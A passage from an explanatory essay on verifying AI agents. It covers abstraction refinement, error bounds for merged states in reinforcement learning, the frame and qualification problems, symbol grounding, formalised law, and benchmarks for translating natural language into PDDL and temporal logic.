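Their later article works through a system with twelve states, which an abstraction merges into four groups: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}. The verifier reports a bad run that passes through all four groups in order. To replay it, the tool starts with states 1, 2 and 3, from which the system can reach 4, 5 and 6. From those, the only state it can reach in the third group is 9, and 9 has no transition to the fourth group. The bad run appeared in the abstract model only because state 7, which the system never reaches, does have such a transition. Putting 7 and 9 into separate groups, with 8 in either one, eliminates the false alarm.

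There are often many ways to split a group. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split that adds the fewest abstract states is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They use a faster method that gives a good split but not always the best. Two existing tools had failed to verify a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 one-bit memory cells, but the prototype by Clarke and colleagues found a subtle error in it and needed only three refinements.

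For a finite system, the procedure always ends, because each refinement splits a group and eventually every group would contain a single state. It may never end for a program with unlimited whole numbers. Suppose a program sets *x* and *y* to 0, adds 1 to both as many times as the user likes, and then subtracts 1 from both until *x* is 0. The claim to prove is that *y* is then also 0. The tool might first find a false alarm in which the user adds 1 once, and eliminate it by recording whether *x* = 1 and whether *y* = 1. It might then find another in which the user adds 1 twice, and so on without end. Recording whether *x* = *y* would be enough to prove the claim, but the basic procedure does not guarantee that the tool will try it.

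A better starting vocabulary can help. *Octagons*, which Cousot lists alongside intervals, also record limits on the sum and difference of two variables, so they can express *x* = *y*. *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* (Yavuz, 2017) describes a tool for systems with infinitely many states that first works out what caused a false alarm. The tool then adds facts to the vocabulary if it was too coarse, or delays an approximation such as widening if it was applied too early.

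### The cost of merging states in a decision problem

So far we have used abstractions to check whether a system breaks a rule. An agent that maximises reward needs an abstraction that leads it to good decisions. Let γ (here a number, not the concretisation map) be the *discount*, so that a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value. If each reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a discounted total of more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

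The safest states to merge are *bisimilar* ones. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability, from either state, of leading to each group of bisimilar states. An agent that treats them as one state loses no reward, because any sequence of actions earns the same on average from both. At the refund desk, two customers who differ only in their names could be bisimilar. But real situations are seldom exactly alike, and *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that finding an exact abstraction often requires first solving the task it was meant to simplify.

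Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore asked how much an agent loses by merging states that are only similar. The *optimal action value* of an action in a state is the expected total reward for taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose that, for any two merged states and any action, these values differ by at most ε. If the agent follows the best policy for the abstract problem, then from any starting state its loss, compared with the best policy for the real problem, is at most

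2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps.

1. The abstract problem averages over merged states. This can introduce an error of up to ε at each step, so an action's value in the abstract problem differs from its real value by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).
2. The agent chooses the action that looks best in the abstract problem. That action may be worse than it looks by ε/(1 − γ), and the truly best action may be better than it looks by the same amount, so the choice costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
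3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted costs multiplies the total by another 1/(1 − γ).

| Discount γ | Difference ε | Largest possible loss under the bound | Highest possible total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

In the top row, the bound equals the highest possible reward, so even a policy that earns nothing satisfies it. When ε is fifty times smaller, the agent is guaranteed to lose at most 2% of the maximum. But at γ = 0.99, the same ε allows a loss of 20%, and at γ = 0.999 the bound is useless again. The number of steps that matter to the agent is roughly 1/(1 − γ), so these discounts correspond to looking 10, 100 and 1,000 steps ahead. The bound is informative only if ε is less than (1 − γ)/2, so an agent that looks ten times further ahead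 needs an abstraction ten times more precise.

These are worst cases, and the actual loss may be much smaller. But the bound assumes that we know how close the optimal action values are, which again is hard to determine before solving the task. Comparing rewards and transition probabilities directly avoids this problem, but Abel and colleagues prove only a much weaker bound for it, which grows with the number of concrete states. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, that bound is about 180, which is more than the largest possible loss of 10.

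More recent bounds also loosen as the horizon grows. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the gap between a policy's return in an abstract model and its return in the real problem. If the model's rewards are exact but its transition probabilities are off by up to 0.01, the bound allows a gap of 0.9 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, and 99 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) studies agents that plan over abstract states and leave the detailed movements to lower-level controllers. Its bound is an improvement because it grows with the number of abstract states rather than concrete ones, but it still divides by (1 − γ)².

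### Learned world models with measured error

Agents increasingly learn their own abstractions. A neural network called an encoder maps each observation, such as a screen image, to a compact internal state. Another part of the system learns to predict rewards and transitions between these states. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), most methods for verifying learned policies work on some abstraction of the agent and its environment, so interpreting a guarantee requires knowing what the abstraction preserved.

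Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, measure the error of such a model while the agent is learning. Their *reward loss* L_R is the average difference between real and predicted rewards, and their *transition loss* L_P is the average distance between real and predicted next states. They prove that the difference between a new policy's return in the model and its return in the real environment is at most

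N × (L_R/γ + K × L_P) / (1/D − γ)

Here N is the average length of an episode, K depends on how sharply the model's predictions change between nearby states, and D is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action, compared with the policy that collected the data. The bound holds only if D is less than 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, the new policy can therefore raise an action's probability by at most about 1% of its original value.

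The restriction is necessary because the losses are averages over what the agent has experienced. Delgrange and colleagues describe a model that predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the real rewards are negative. The agent has hardly ever been there, so the mistake barely affects the measured losses, but a planner that uses the model will go straight to that region. An over-approximation would have to include the real outcome, however rarely the agent had seen it. Delgrange gives a similar example of a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor. Its model predicts that a shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it.

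A change in behaviour can also invalidate an abstraction that was harmless before. In another example from Delgrange and colleagues, an encoder merges two states in which the agent almost always takes the same action, with almost the same result. The agent then discovers a different action that gives a reward of 2 in the good state and −20 in the other. If the agent is in the good state 90% of the time, the new action's average reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2. The agent should use the new action only in the good state, but it cannot while the encoder merges the two.

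Delgrange and colleagues built a small maze with this structure, which the agent saw only as pixels. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to merge the two critical cells and scored about 4.8, while their own algorithm, DeepSPI, learned to keep them separate and scored about 8. DeepSPI also did better overall than PPO on 57 Atari games. However, it only discourages large policy changes and does not strictly enforce the theorem's limit, because that is much harder in practice. A variant that learned its policy entirely from runs simulated by the world model had a lower median score than the ordinary algorithms.

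### Dependence on the question

Under Clarke and colleagues' definition, a suitable abstraction may merge two states only if every basic formula in the specification has the same truth value in both. In one of their examples, *x* and *y* can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the only conditions in the program and specification are *x* = *y*, *x* < *y* and *y* = 2. The abstraction reduces the nine pairs of values to five groups, one of which contains both (0, 0) and (1, 1). It therefore preserves whether each of the three conditions holds, but not whether *x* is 0.

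Abstractions for decision-making depend on the task in the same way, because bisimilar states must earn the same rewards. If the airline extends its refund period from 24 to 48 hours, a 30-hour-old ticket and a 60-hour-old ticket can no longer share an abstract state, although the tickets have not changed. Konidaris and colleagues showed that a robot needs new symbols when it gains new skills. It may also need new symbols when its goal changes.

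No abstraction can be exact for every task that a general-purpose agent might receive, because an abstraction simplifies by merging states, and a task may depend on the difference between two merged states. The designer can guess which distinctions future tasks will need, or the agent can build a new abstraction for each task. Delgrange proposes the second approach, in which a language model writes a new world model when circumstances change, such as when a corridor is blocked, and a verifier checks it. He presents this as a research agenda, and warns that the generated models may be inconsistent and that errors in the abstraction can grow as the agent repeatedly revises it.

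Building a new abstraction also requires access to the details the old one left out. A program verifier can return to the program's text, which contains them all. An agent planning the birthday trip might have reduced each hotel to a price and a location, which is enough to check the budget exactly. When the child mentions the knee operation, the agent has to search the hotels' websites again for lifts and steps, and some hotels will not have listed them.

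## What a finite description leaves out of the world

An abstraction leaves out details that someone knew and could restore. A description of an open setting also leaves out things its author never thought of, or thought too obvious to write down. Researchers who tried to describe everyday action in logic soon had trouble stating what an action leaves unchanged (the frame problem), what it changes indirectly (the ramification problem), and what must be true for it to work (the qualification problem).

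### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into the frame problem in 1969. As *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* recounts, they were trying to describe in logic how one person starts a telephone conversation with another by looking up a number and dialling it. To make the proof work, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

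In ordinary logic, a formula for what an action changes implies nothing about what it leaves unchanged. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two rules, in which painting an object gives it the new colour and moving it gives it the new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the rules imply that it is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because moving it might have changed its colour. To rule this out, the description needs a *frame axiom*, a formula stating that a particular action does not change a particular property. A description with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms.

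The planning model of the refund desk had three actions and six properties, which makes 18 action-property pairs. Four of those pairs are effects: asking supplies the details, identifying makes the customer identified, and a refund makes the ticket refunded and no longer valid. Each of the other 14 needs a frame axiom, which states that the action leaves the property unchanged. The model needs still more axioms to establish that refunding one ticket doesn't change other tickets. For an agent with 100 tools, each of which changes five out of 1,000 properties, the model would need 99,500 frame axioms.

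STRIPS avoids this by assuming that whatever an operator does not mention stays the same. But Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that STRIPS and similar planners work only on problems where the agent can have complete information about the state. He also distinguishes the *representational* frame problem, the effort of writing down non-effects, from the *inferential* frame problem, the effort of computing them.

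Raymond Reiter's answer to the representational problem, published in 1991 as "a simple solution (sometimes)", was the *successor state axiom*. Each property F gets one formula:

F holds after action *a* ⇔ *a* makes F true, or F held before and *a* does not make it false.

For the refund desk, ticket *t* is valid after action *a* if and only if it was valid before and *a* is not a refund of *t*. Six such formulas replace all the frame axioms. They work because each one lists every way its property can change, so any action not on the list must leave the property unchanged.

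Thielscher illustrates the method with a murder case. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning. A witness reports that the nephew had no chance to poison the tea beforehand. In Thielscher's axioms, a living person dies only by drinking something poisoned, and a drink becomes poisoned only when somebody mixes something poisoned into it. It follows that the milk was poisoned. The proof is valid, but the axioms would imply the same conclusion even if the nephew had smeared the poison on the rim of the cup, because they don't include that action.

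Thielscher explicitly states that the method requires a fixed, finite set of relevant actions. If the airline later lets a second computer system cancel tickets, the desk's "if and only if" axiom for "valid" becomes false. This is worse than having too few frame axioms, because a false axiom lets a verifier prove false statements, while missing axioms only prevent it from proving some true ones.

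The inferential problem took more work. With ordinary successor state axioms, a proof that needs a fact ten steps after the agent learned it has to carry that fact through each step separately. An alternative with one axiom per action produces the whole next state at once, but only if the starting state is completely known. Thielscher removed this restriction by writing a state as the known facts joined to a variable that stands for everything else. His method covers deterministic actions that cannot have infinitely many effects.

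The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", and that seems right for a setting with a complete list of actions. But an open setting can include hidden actions from outside and unnamed events, and Brachman and Levesque (2005) note that the basic formalism allows neither, among other limitations.

### Relevance

Philosophers took the name "frame problem" for the broader question of how an agent can tell which of its beliefs an action affects. If a robot takes a teacup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard, it has to update the locations of both the cup and the spoon. A robot with an enormous store of facts can't re-examine them all whenever it moves. Most symbolic programs therefore update only the facts that the action was about, so they might record the cup's new location but still list the spoon as being in the cupboard.

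Restricting attention to relevant facts doesn't solve the problem, because relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled. If it is cleaning, it matters that the shelf that was under the cup is now exposed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can decide in advance which facts are relevant, since any fact might turn out to matter. He compared this to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

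Fodor also questioned the idea that most things stay the same when somebody acts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. Nobody would put fridgeons in a model, but the example shows that it is safe to assume everything else stays the same only when the model's vocabulary is well chosen.

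Whoever writes a verifier's model has to solve the relevance problem, because the verifier checks only the properties in that model. A programmer can solve it once for the refund desk, without time pressure, but a general-purpose agent would need a person or program to solve it again for each new task.

### Indirect effects

The spoon that moves with the cup is an example of the ramification problem. Writing every indirect effect into every action is hopeless, so the natural remedy is to state general laws, such as that a container's contents move with it. But such a law does not determine what happens next.

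Suppose a lamp is lit exactly when two switches are both closed. Switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed, and the lamp is off. If somebody closes switch 1, a single further change can satisfy the law in two ways: the lamp comes on, or switch 2 springs open. Both outcomes fit the law equally well, so to get the right one, the model also needs a causal rule that closing switch 1 turns on the lamp if switch 2 is closed. A program can then apply the direct effect of an action and follow the causal rules from there.

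Someone still has to know the rules that affect a plan and include them in the model. An agent planning the birthday trip might find that a return ticket costs less than a single, and decide to buy the return and use only the flight home. Many airlines cancel the remaining flights on a ticket when a passenger misses the first, so the mother would get to the airport and find she had no seat. If the model lacks that rule, a verifier will still confirm that the plan gets her home.

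### The rowing boat

The qualification problem concerns what must be true for an action to succeed. McCarthy's *Circumscription* uses the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another condition.

McCarthy develops the point with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The usual formalisation records only how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the starting bank. That gives at most 32 states, and a program can quickly find an 11-crossing solution. But McCarthy imagines someone who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, which the puzzle neither mentions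 nor excludes. If you exclude bridges, this person suggests a helicopter. If you tell him the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

McCarthy's remedy was to write the rule as "a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it", and to assume that nothing prevents it except what the known facts require. The general method, *circumscription*, assumes that a property P applies to as few things as the facts allow. Let A be the facts, and let A(Φ) be the same facts with some other condition Φ in place of P. Circumscription adds, for every Φ:

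[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

In other words, if the facts would still be true with Φ in place of P, and everything that satisfies Φ also satisfies P, then only things that satisfy Φ satisfy P. For example, suppose P(x) means "x is a block", Φ(x) means "x is A, B or C", and the facts are that A, B and C are blocks. Both conditions hold, so A, B and C are the only blocks.

If we then learn that D is a block, this Φ no longer fits the facts, and we have to withdraw the conclusion. That cannot happen in ordinary logic, which is *monotonic*, meaning that a proof from some set of facts is still a proof when we add more. Circumscription and other methods of default reasoning are *nonmonotonic*. Everyday planning requires this, because without defaults an agent could never conclude that a boat is usable.

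A conclusion of this kind is a poor basis for a lasting guarantee. A checker can confirm every step of the derivation, but the derivation assumes that the facts include everything relevant, which McCarthy calls a conjecture. In a puzzle, that assumption is safe by convention. If six people actually faced this problem at a riverbank, he writes, one would treat the assumption as a hypothesis and perhaps look around for a bridge.

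Default reasoning can also give the wrong answer when no facts are missing. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, complained that researchers had hardly tried these logics on practical problems. They became known for a simple test in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a man called Fred. By default, facts persist, so the gun should stay loaded and Fred should die. But in another possible history, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each history contains exactly one exception to the rule that facts persist, so merely minimising exceptions does not single out the right one. Later versions of these logics fixed this, though not easily.

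Some people suggested using probabilities instead, since a bridge or a sea monster is unlikely. McCarthy replied that people settle on the normal interpretation before such possibilities occur to them. Calculating probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes, and here that list is incomplete.

The qualification problem does less harm to safety proofs than to proofs of success. A designer can over-approximate the outcomes by allowing for any action to fail, so that rowing leads either to the far bank or to somewhere else. A proof that the missionaries are never outnumbered then holds even if the boat leaks, provided the model includes the places where a leaking boat might leave them. But nobody can prove from that model that the party gets across, which is closer to what people usually ask of an agent.

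### When a symbol applies

A model may lack a fact or rule, but it can also have the right symbols while the system applies them to the wrong things. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the underlying question the *symbol grounding problem*. He compared a purely symbolic program to a person trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things they refer to. Harnad proposed connecting elementary symbols to categories learned from the senses and defining other symbols in terms of those, so "zebra" could be defined as "horse" plus "stripes".

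Driverless cars do roughly this, with a neural network that labels what a camera sees. But it is extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to specify formally what the network should do. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels is 1.8 million numbers, and no one can write down which combinations show a pedestrian. Replacing the neural network with another kind of program would not help, because there would still be no formal definition of "pedestrian".

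A proof that the car always brakes for pedestrians is therefore a proof that it brakes whenever the network outputs "pedestrian". If the proof covers every case in which the label is right, then

probability of failing to brake ≤ probability that the label is wrong.

Only testing can supply the number on the right. If the network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the car meets 50 a day, the network will miss one about every 200 days, however good the proof is. The misses may also cluster, for example on a foggy evening, in which case the average understates the danger at those times.

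Designers can sometimes use symbols that are easier to define. For example, a specification that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. The perception system still has to detect objects and judge distances, and the car will also brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

The refund desk has the same weakness, although its symbols are database entries. A verifier can prove that no refund happens before the desk records Ana as identified, but the desk will identify a thief as Ana if the thief has her e-mail address.

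### Open texture and formalised law

Some words are hard to formalise even when the facts are clear. A sign that bans vehicles from a park certainly applies to a car, but the people who put it up never decided whether it applies to a child's pedal car. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of language *open texture*, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who made the park example famous, argued that legal rules have it too.

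Statutes make a good test of how far formalisation can go, because their drafters already try to be exact. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program. The Act's first rule translates easily. A person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time, the person's father or mother was a citizen or was settled there:

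citizen(x) ← born_in_UK(x) ∧ born_after_start(x) ∧ parent(y, x) ∧ (citizen(y) ∨ settled(y))

(This simplified version leaves out the dates at which each condition has to hold.)

The next rule in the Act needs default reasoning. It treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as having been born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". If the parents turn up a year later and do not qualify, the conclusion that the child is a citizen no longer follows. An official using the program would need to know whether the child is a citizen and what might still change that answer.

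Other parts of the Act translate without becoming clearer. An applicant for naturalisation must be "of good character" and have "sufficient knowledge" of English, Welsh or Scottish Gaelic. A program can contain the symbol good_character(x), but a person has to decide whether it is true and type in the answer. Even "settled", which looks like a plain fact, depends on whether someone is "ordinarily resident", a phrase courts have had to interpret.

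Catala, a programming language for statutes that Denis Merigoux and colleagues presented in 2021, has built-in defaults. Laws often state a general rule first and exceptions later, so a Catala program lets an exception override the rule, and reports a conflict if two exceptions apply at once. Merigoux and colleagues used it to formalise the French rules on family benefits, and found a bug in the official implementation. Defaults are much safer here than in McCarthy's river-crossing puzzle, because the legislature publishes the list of exceptions and nobody can add one without amending the law.

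Benefit calculations suit formalization because they depend largely on ages, incomes and dates. An airline that promised late refunds to customers with a "reasonable excuse" would have to use judgment, like the official assessing good character. It could replace the phrase with a list of accepted excuses, such as illness, bereavement and jury service. The list would be easy to check, but the airline would then refuse a customer whose house had flooded.

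### The objections of Dreyfus and Brooks

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought these difficulties had a common source. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a program can recognise its context only by picking out relevant features, but which features are relevant depends on a broader context, which the program must recognise in the same way, and so on without end. He held that people escape this regress because they are already familiar with how things in the world behave, and that this familiarity is not a set of stored statements. Critics in this tradition also noted that AI's successes came from chess and toy worlds, where someone had fixed the relevant facts in advance.

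The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to stored models on engineering grounds. His robots of the late 1980s had no central description of their surroundings. They sensed and reacted, on the principle that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and contains every detail. Dreyfus approved of the direction but not the result, because he thought the robots responded only to fixed features of the environment and not to what those features meant in a changing situation.

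Brooks's approach may well produce better robots by doing without an internal model of the world, but a proof about how such a robot behaves still requires a model. To prove that the robot never falls down the stairs, someone must describe the robot, the stairs and how slippery the floor is.

The usual reply to both men is that all of science and engineering relies on finite models. An engineer designing a bridge doesn't list everything that could happen to it. She calculates with a few loads and adds a safety margin, and someone inspects the bridge every few years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that Dreyfus's argument need not worry AI researchers who want only useful programs, not human-level intelligence. Drew McDermott argued that people also fail to foresee the consequences of their actions, so perfect judgement of relevance is the wrong standard. Fodor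 accepted that human reasoning is limited but answered that a designer can't learn from this where to put the limits.

The engineers' reply is convincing for the refund desk but weaker for a general-purpose agent, because the bridge engineer relies on more than her model. She knows from a long record of bridge failures which simplifications are dangerous, and a weight limit keeps the traffic within her assumptions. An agent that takes on whatever people ask of it has no such record for each task and no similar limit on the requests it receives.

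### Everyday knowledge from language models

McCarthy and Hayes expected programs to get common sense from people who wrote it down. *A critique of pure reason* (McDermott, 1987) describes Hayes's 1978 proposal for an all-out effort to formalise everyday knowledge in first-order logic. The largest attempt, the CYC project, used huge resources and produced what *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* calls "rather unimpressive results".

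Language models acquired much of this knowledge from text, without anyone formalising it. If a model today is asked what might stop a rowing boat from crossing a river, it will mention the oars, a leak and the current, and probably won't mention sea monsters. It can also work out that a spoon moves with its cup, or that a recent knee operation matters when someone is choosing a holiday. Dreyfus was largely right that writing down facts would not give machines common sense, but his argument from relevance no longer shows that machines must lack it in practice.

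None of this knowledge arrives in a form that a verifier can use as a premise, however. A language model can propose missing conditions for a planning model, and a longer list is a better list, but no one can prove that it is complete. The language model can also decide whether a symbol applies. Suppose the airline lets it judge excuses for late refunds. In the temporal logic used earlier, the rule would be

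G(late_refund → once judged_reasonable)

A verifier can prove that an agent obeys this rule, meaning that it grants a late refund only after the language model has judged the customer's excuse reasonable. The proof does not establish that the judgement is correct, and customers who want money have a strong incentive to find out which excuses the model accepts.

A human official's opinion about good character is also outside the proof, and a language model may sometimes judge better than a tired official. But officials differ, and an applicant can appeal to another one. If an airline uses one model at every desk, a story that fools it at one desk will probably work at the others.

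Robots that move among people face all these difficulties together. In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda based on discussions at a programme of that year's AAAI conference. They observe that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise precisely, while pixels and neural activations are precise but have no readable meaning. They want verification to work on structures between these levels, such as *scene graphs*, which record the objects in view and how they relate. Because perception is uncertain, these structures would also have to represent doubt, so that a robot could reason about something that is probably a child.

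Zheng and colleagues consider language models promising for turning written requirements into test scenarios. They report, however, that the scenarios can include unrealistic arrangements of objects and physically impossible conditions, so people often have to check them. To reduce these errors, they recommend combining the language model with explicit rules about physics and the domain. These rules can reject a scenario with a car placed in mid-air, but they can't add a hazard that both the rule writers and the language model left out.

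Zheng and colleagues say that fully verifying such systems in the open world is currently infeasible, and that end-to-end verification is computationally intractable. They propose instead to prove properties of separate modules under stated assumptions, and to monitor those assumptions while the robot works. If an assumption fails, the robot would switch to a more cautious controller, stay within a restricted area or ask a person for help.

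Such a fallback works only if the failure shows up in something the robot measures and there is a safe state to retreat to. A delivery robot can usually stop where it is, but an agent halfway through booking the birthday trip may have bought nonrefundable flights for a week when every suitable hotel turns out to be full.

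## Translating ordinary language into specifications

Specialists used to write formal specifications by hand, so few organisations had any. *Autoformalisation* uses an AI system to translate a request, a company policy or a mathematical problem from ordinary language into a formal one. Language models now do this in seconds, and a parser accepts nearly everything they write. *Semantic correctness*, a match between the formula and what the original writer meant, is harder to establish. That meaning exists only in prose or in somebody's head, so no program can prove the match.

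### From a request to a formula

The pipeline in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) shows the usual steps. It starts with a prose description and a PDDL domain file, which defines the possible actions. A language model then writes the rest of the planning problem. Suppose the request at the refund desk is "Ana wants her money back for ticket T1, which she bought an hour ago."

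1. **Candidate:** The model lists the objects (Ana and T1), the starting facts (she owns T1, and it is valid and recent) and the goal, (refunded T1).
2. **Syntax check:** A parser tests the grammar. Another program tests whether each predicate exists in the domain file and has the right number of arguments.
3. **Planning check:** A planner searches for a plan, and a separate validator confirms that the plan reaches the goal.
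4. **Meaning check:** A language model acting as critic compares the PDDL with the prose and lists any discrepancies.
5. **Repair:** If a check fails, the first model gets its draft back with the complaints and makes the smallest changes that would fix them. It has three attempts in all.

If the model omits (recent T1), the refund can never go ahead, so the planner finds no plan, which reveals the error. If the model instead adds (identified Ana) to the starting facts because the request calls her Ana, the file is still well-formed and the planner finds a valid one-step plan to pay her. Only the critic could detect that the desk never checked who she was.

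### Planetarium

In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how often translations go wrong in this way. They used hand-written templates to generate 145,918 pairs, each matching a prose description with a correct PDDL problem. The problems come from three standard puzzles, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarise, for example by asking for all the blocks to be in one tower.

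Comparing a model's answer with the correct file is not straightforward, because many different files can describe the same problem. Zuo and colleagues count two problems as equivalent if renaming the objects in one gives the same starting state and the same set of goal states as the other. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Turn each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact.
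2. Add to each goal any fact that must be true in every goal state the robot can reach. If there are only two blocks, and the goal is to have *a* on *b* and *b* on the table, then the robot's hand must be empty, whether or not the file mentions it.
3. Look for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical.

They prove that this test accepts every correct problem and rejects every incorrect one. Of the problems GPT-4o wrote without seeing worked examples, 96.1% were well-formed and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. The best model they trained for the task, a version of Google's Gemma 2, reached 34.2% correct.

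A large share of the errors came from type declarations. The benchmark's block and ball puzzles do not sort objects into types, but the models kept declaring them, probably because other published versions of these puzzles do. Scores rose considerably when the comparison ignored types, so GPT-4o did not necessarily misread the three in four descriptions it was marked wrong on. Still, the results show that a planner's success is poor evidence of a correct translation. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless introduces a newer benchmark, NL-PDDL-Bench, that uses a planner to verify that the generated problems can be executed.

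### Results for newer models

In their 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in verifying agents, and cite Planetarium's 24.8% and 34.2% as evidence. Those figures are out of date for this kind of puzzle. Rosa and colleagues gave samples of 60 Planetarium problems to three newer models, without worked examples. GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 96.7% right at the first attempt and all 60 after repair. The samples were probably not much easier than the full benchmark, because the smaller GPT-4.1-mini got only 26.7% right. A score of 60 out of 60 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%.

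Planetarium's templates produce prose that is already close to PDDL. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested models on 90 informal goals written by employees of Filuta AI, the researchers' company, most of them by people who had never written PDDL. Six models from 2025 each translated between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly.

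Half of those goals could not be expressed in the vocabulary provided, and the correct response was to explain why. For example, "She will enjoy it" cannot be expressed in a vocabulary that covers only flights, hotels and prices, so a model that writes a formula for it substitutes something else for her enjoyment without the user's approval. Every model wrote a formula for at least two of the 45 inexpressible goals, and GPT-4.1 did so for four. An earlier version of the prompt, which did not explain why a goal might be inexpressible, caused many more of these errors.

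Planning problems with numbers and durations are harder to assess. The full pipeline of Rosa and colleagues accepted 98.3% of GPT-5.5's versions of these problems, but only 6.7% matched the reference file. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 93.3% and 25.0%. The matching test rejects some harmless differences. On Planetarium, for example, only 76.7% of Opus 4.7's answers matched, although all were equivalent to the reference. But the errors that Rosa and colleagues list for the numerical problems include leaving out the quantity to minimise. With that error, a valid plan for the birthday trip could cost twice as much as necessary.

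Work on temporal logic has often used small or older models. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes a system that forces a small model, Mistral-7B, to follow the grammar and gives it relevant examples. The share of well-formed formulas rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, and the share of correct ones from 7.1% to 38.5%. On a harder test, the system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced formulas that were well-formed 93.7% of the time and correct 27.8% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 15.4% on that test when given five examples.

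| Model or system | Language | Well-formed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | PDDL | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with repair | PDDL | 100% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5, with repair | PDDL | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with repair | PDDL | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B in LTLGuard | temporal logic | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| NeuroNL2LTL | temporal logic | 93.7% | 27.8% |

The rows come from different tests, so the table cannot be used to rank planning against temporal logic. Within each row, though, the third column is a poor guide to the fourth.

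In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from real software documents. They judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand and cautiously concluded that such models are becoming viable assistants for a partly automated process. Fifteen requirements are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

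In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that a language model perfectly translated 25.3% of a set of mathematics competition problems into the language of Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) cites a later system whose translator was correct on 76% of problems similar to its training data and 46% of others. Mathematical statements ought to be a favourable case, since mathematicians already write precisely and agree on what their terms mean.

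### A wrong rule with a valid proof

Suppose the airline's policy reads "Refund a ticket only after identifying the customer", and a language model translates it as

G(refund → once identify)

This is the formula given earlier for the version of temporal logic with past operators. It is correct for a conversation with a single customer. But suppose the airline applies it to the desk's log for a whole day:

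1. Ben gives his details, and the desk identifies him.
2. Ben asks about baggage and leaves.
3. A stranger claims to be Ana and asks for a refund on T1.
4. The desk refunds T1 to the stranger.

A refund happens at step 4, where "once identify" is true because of step 1. The run satisfies the formula, although nobody checked the stranger's identity.

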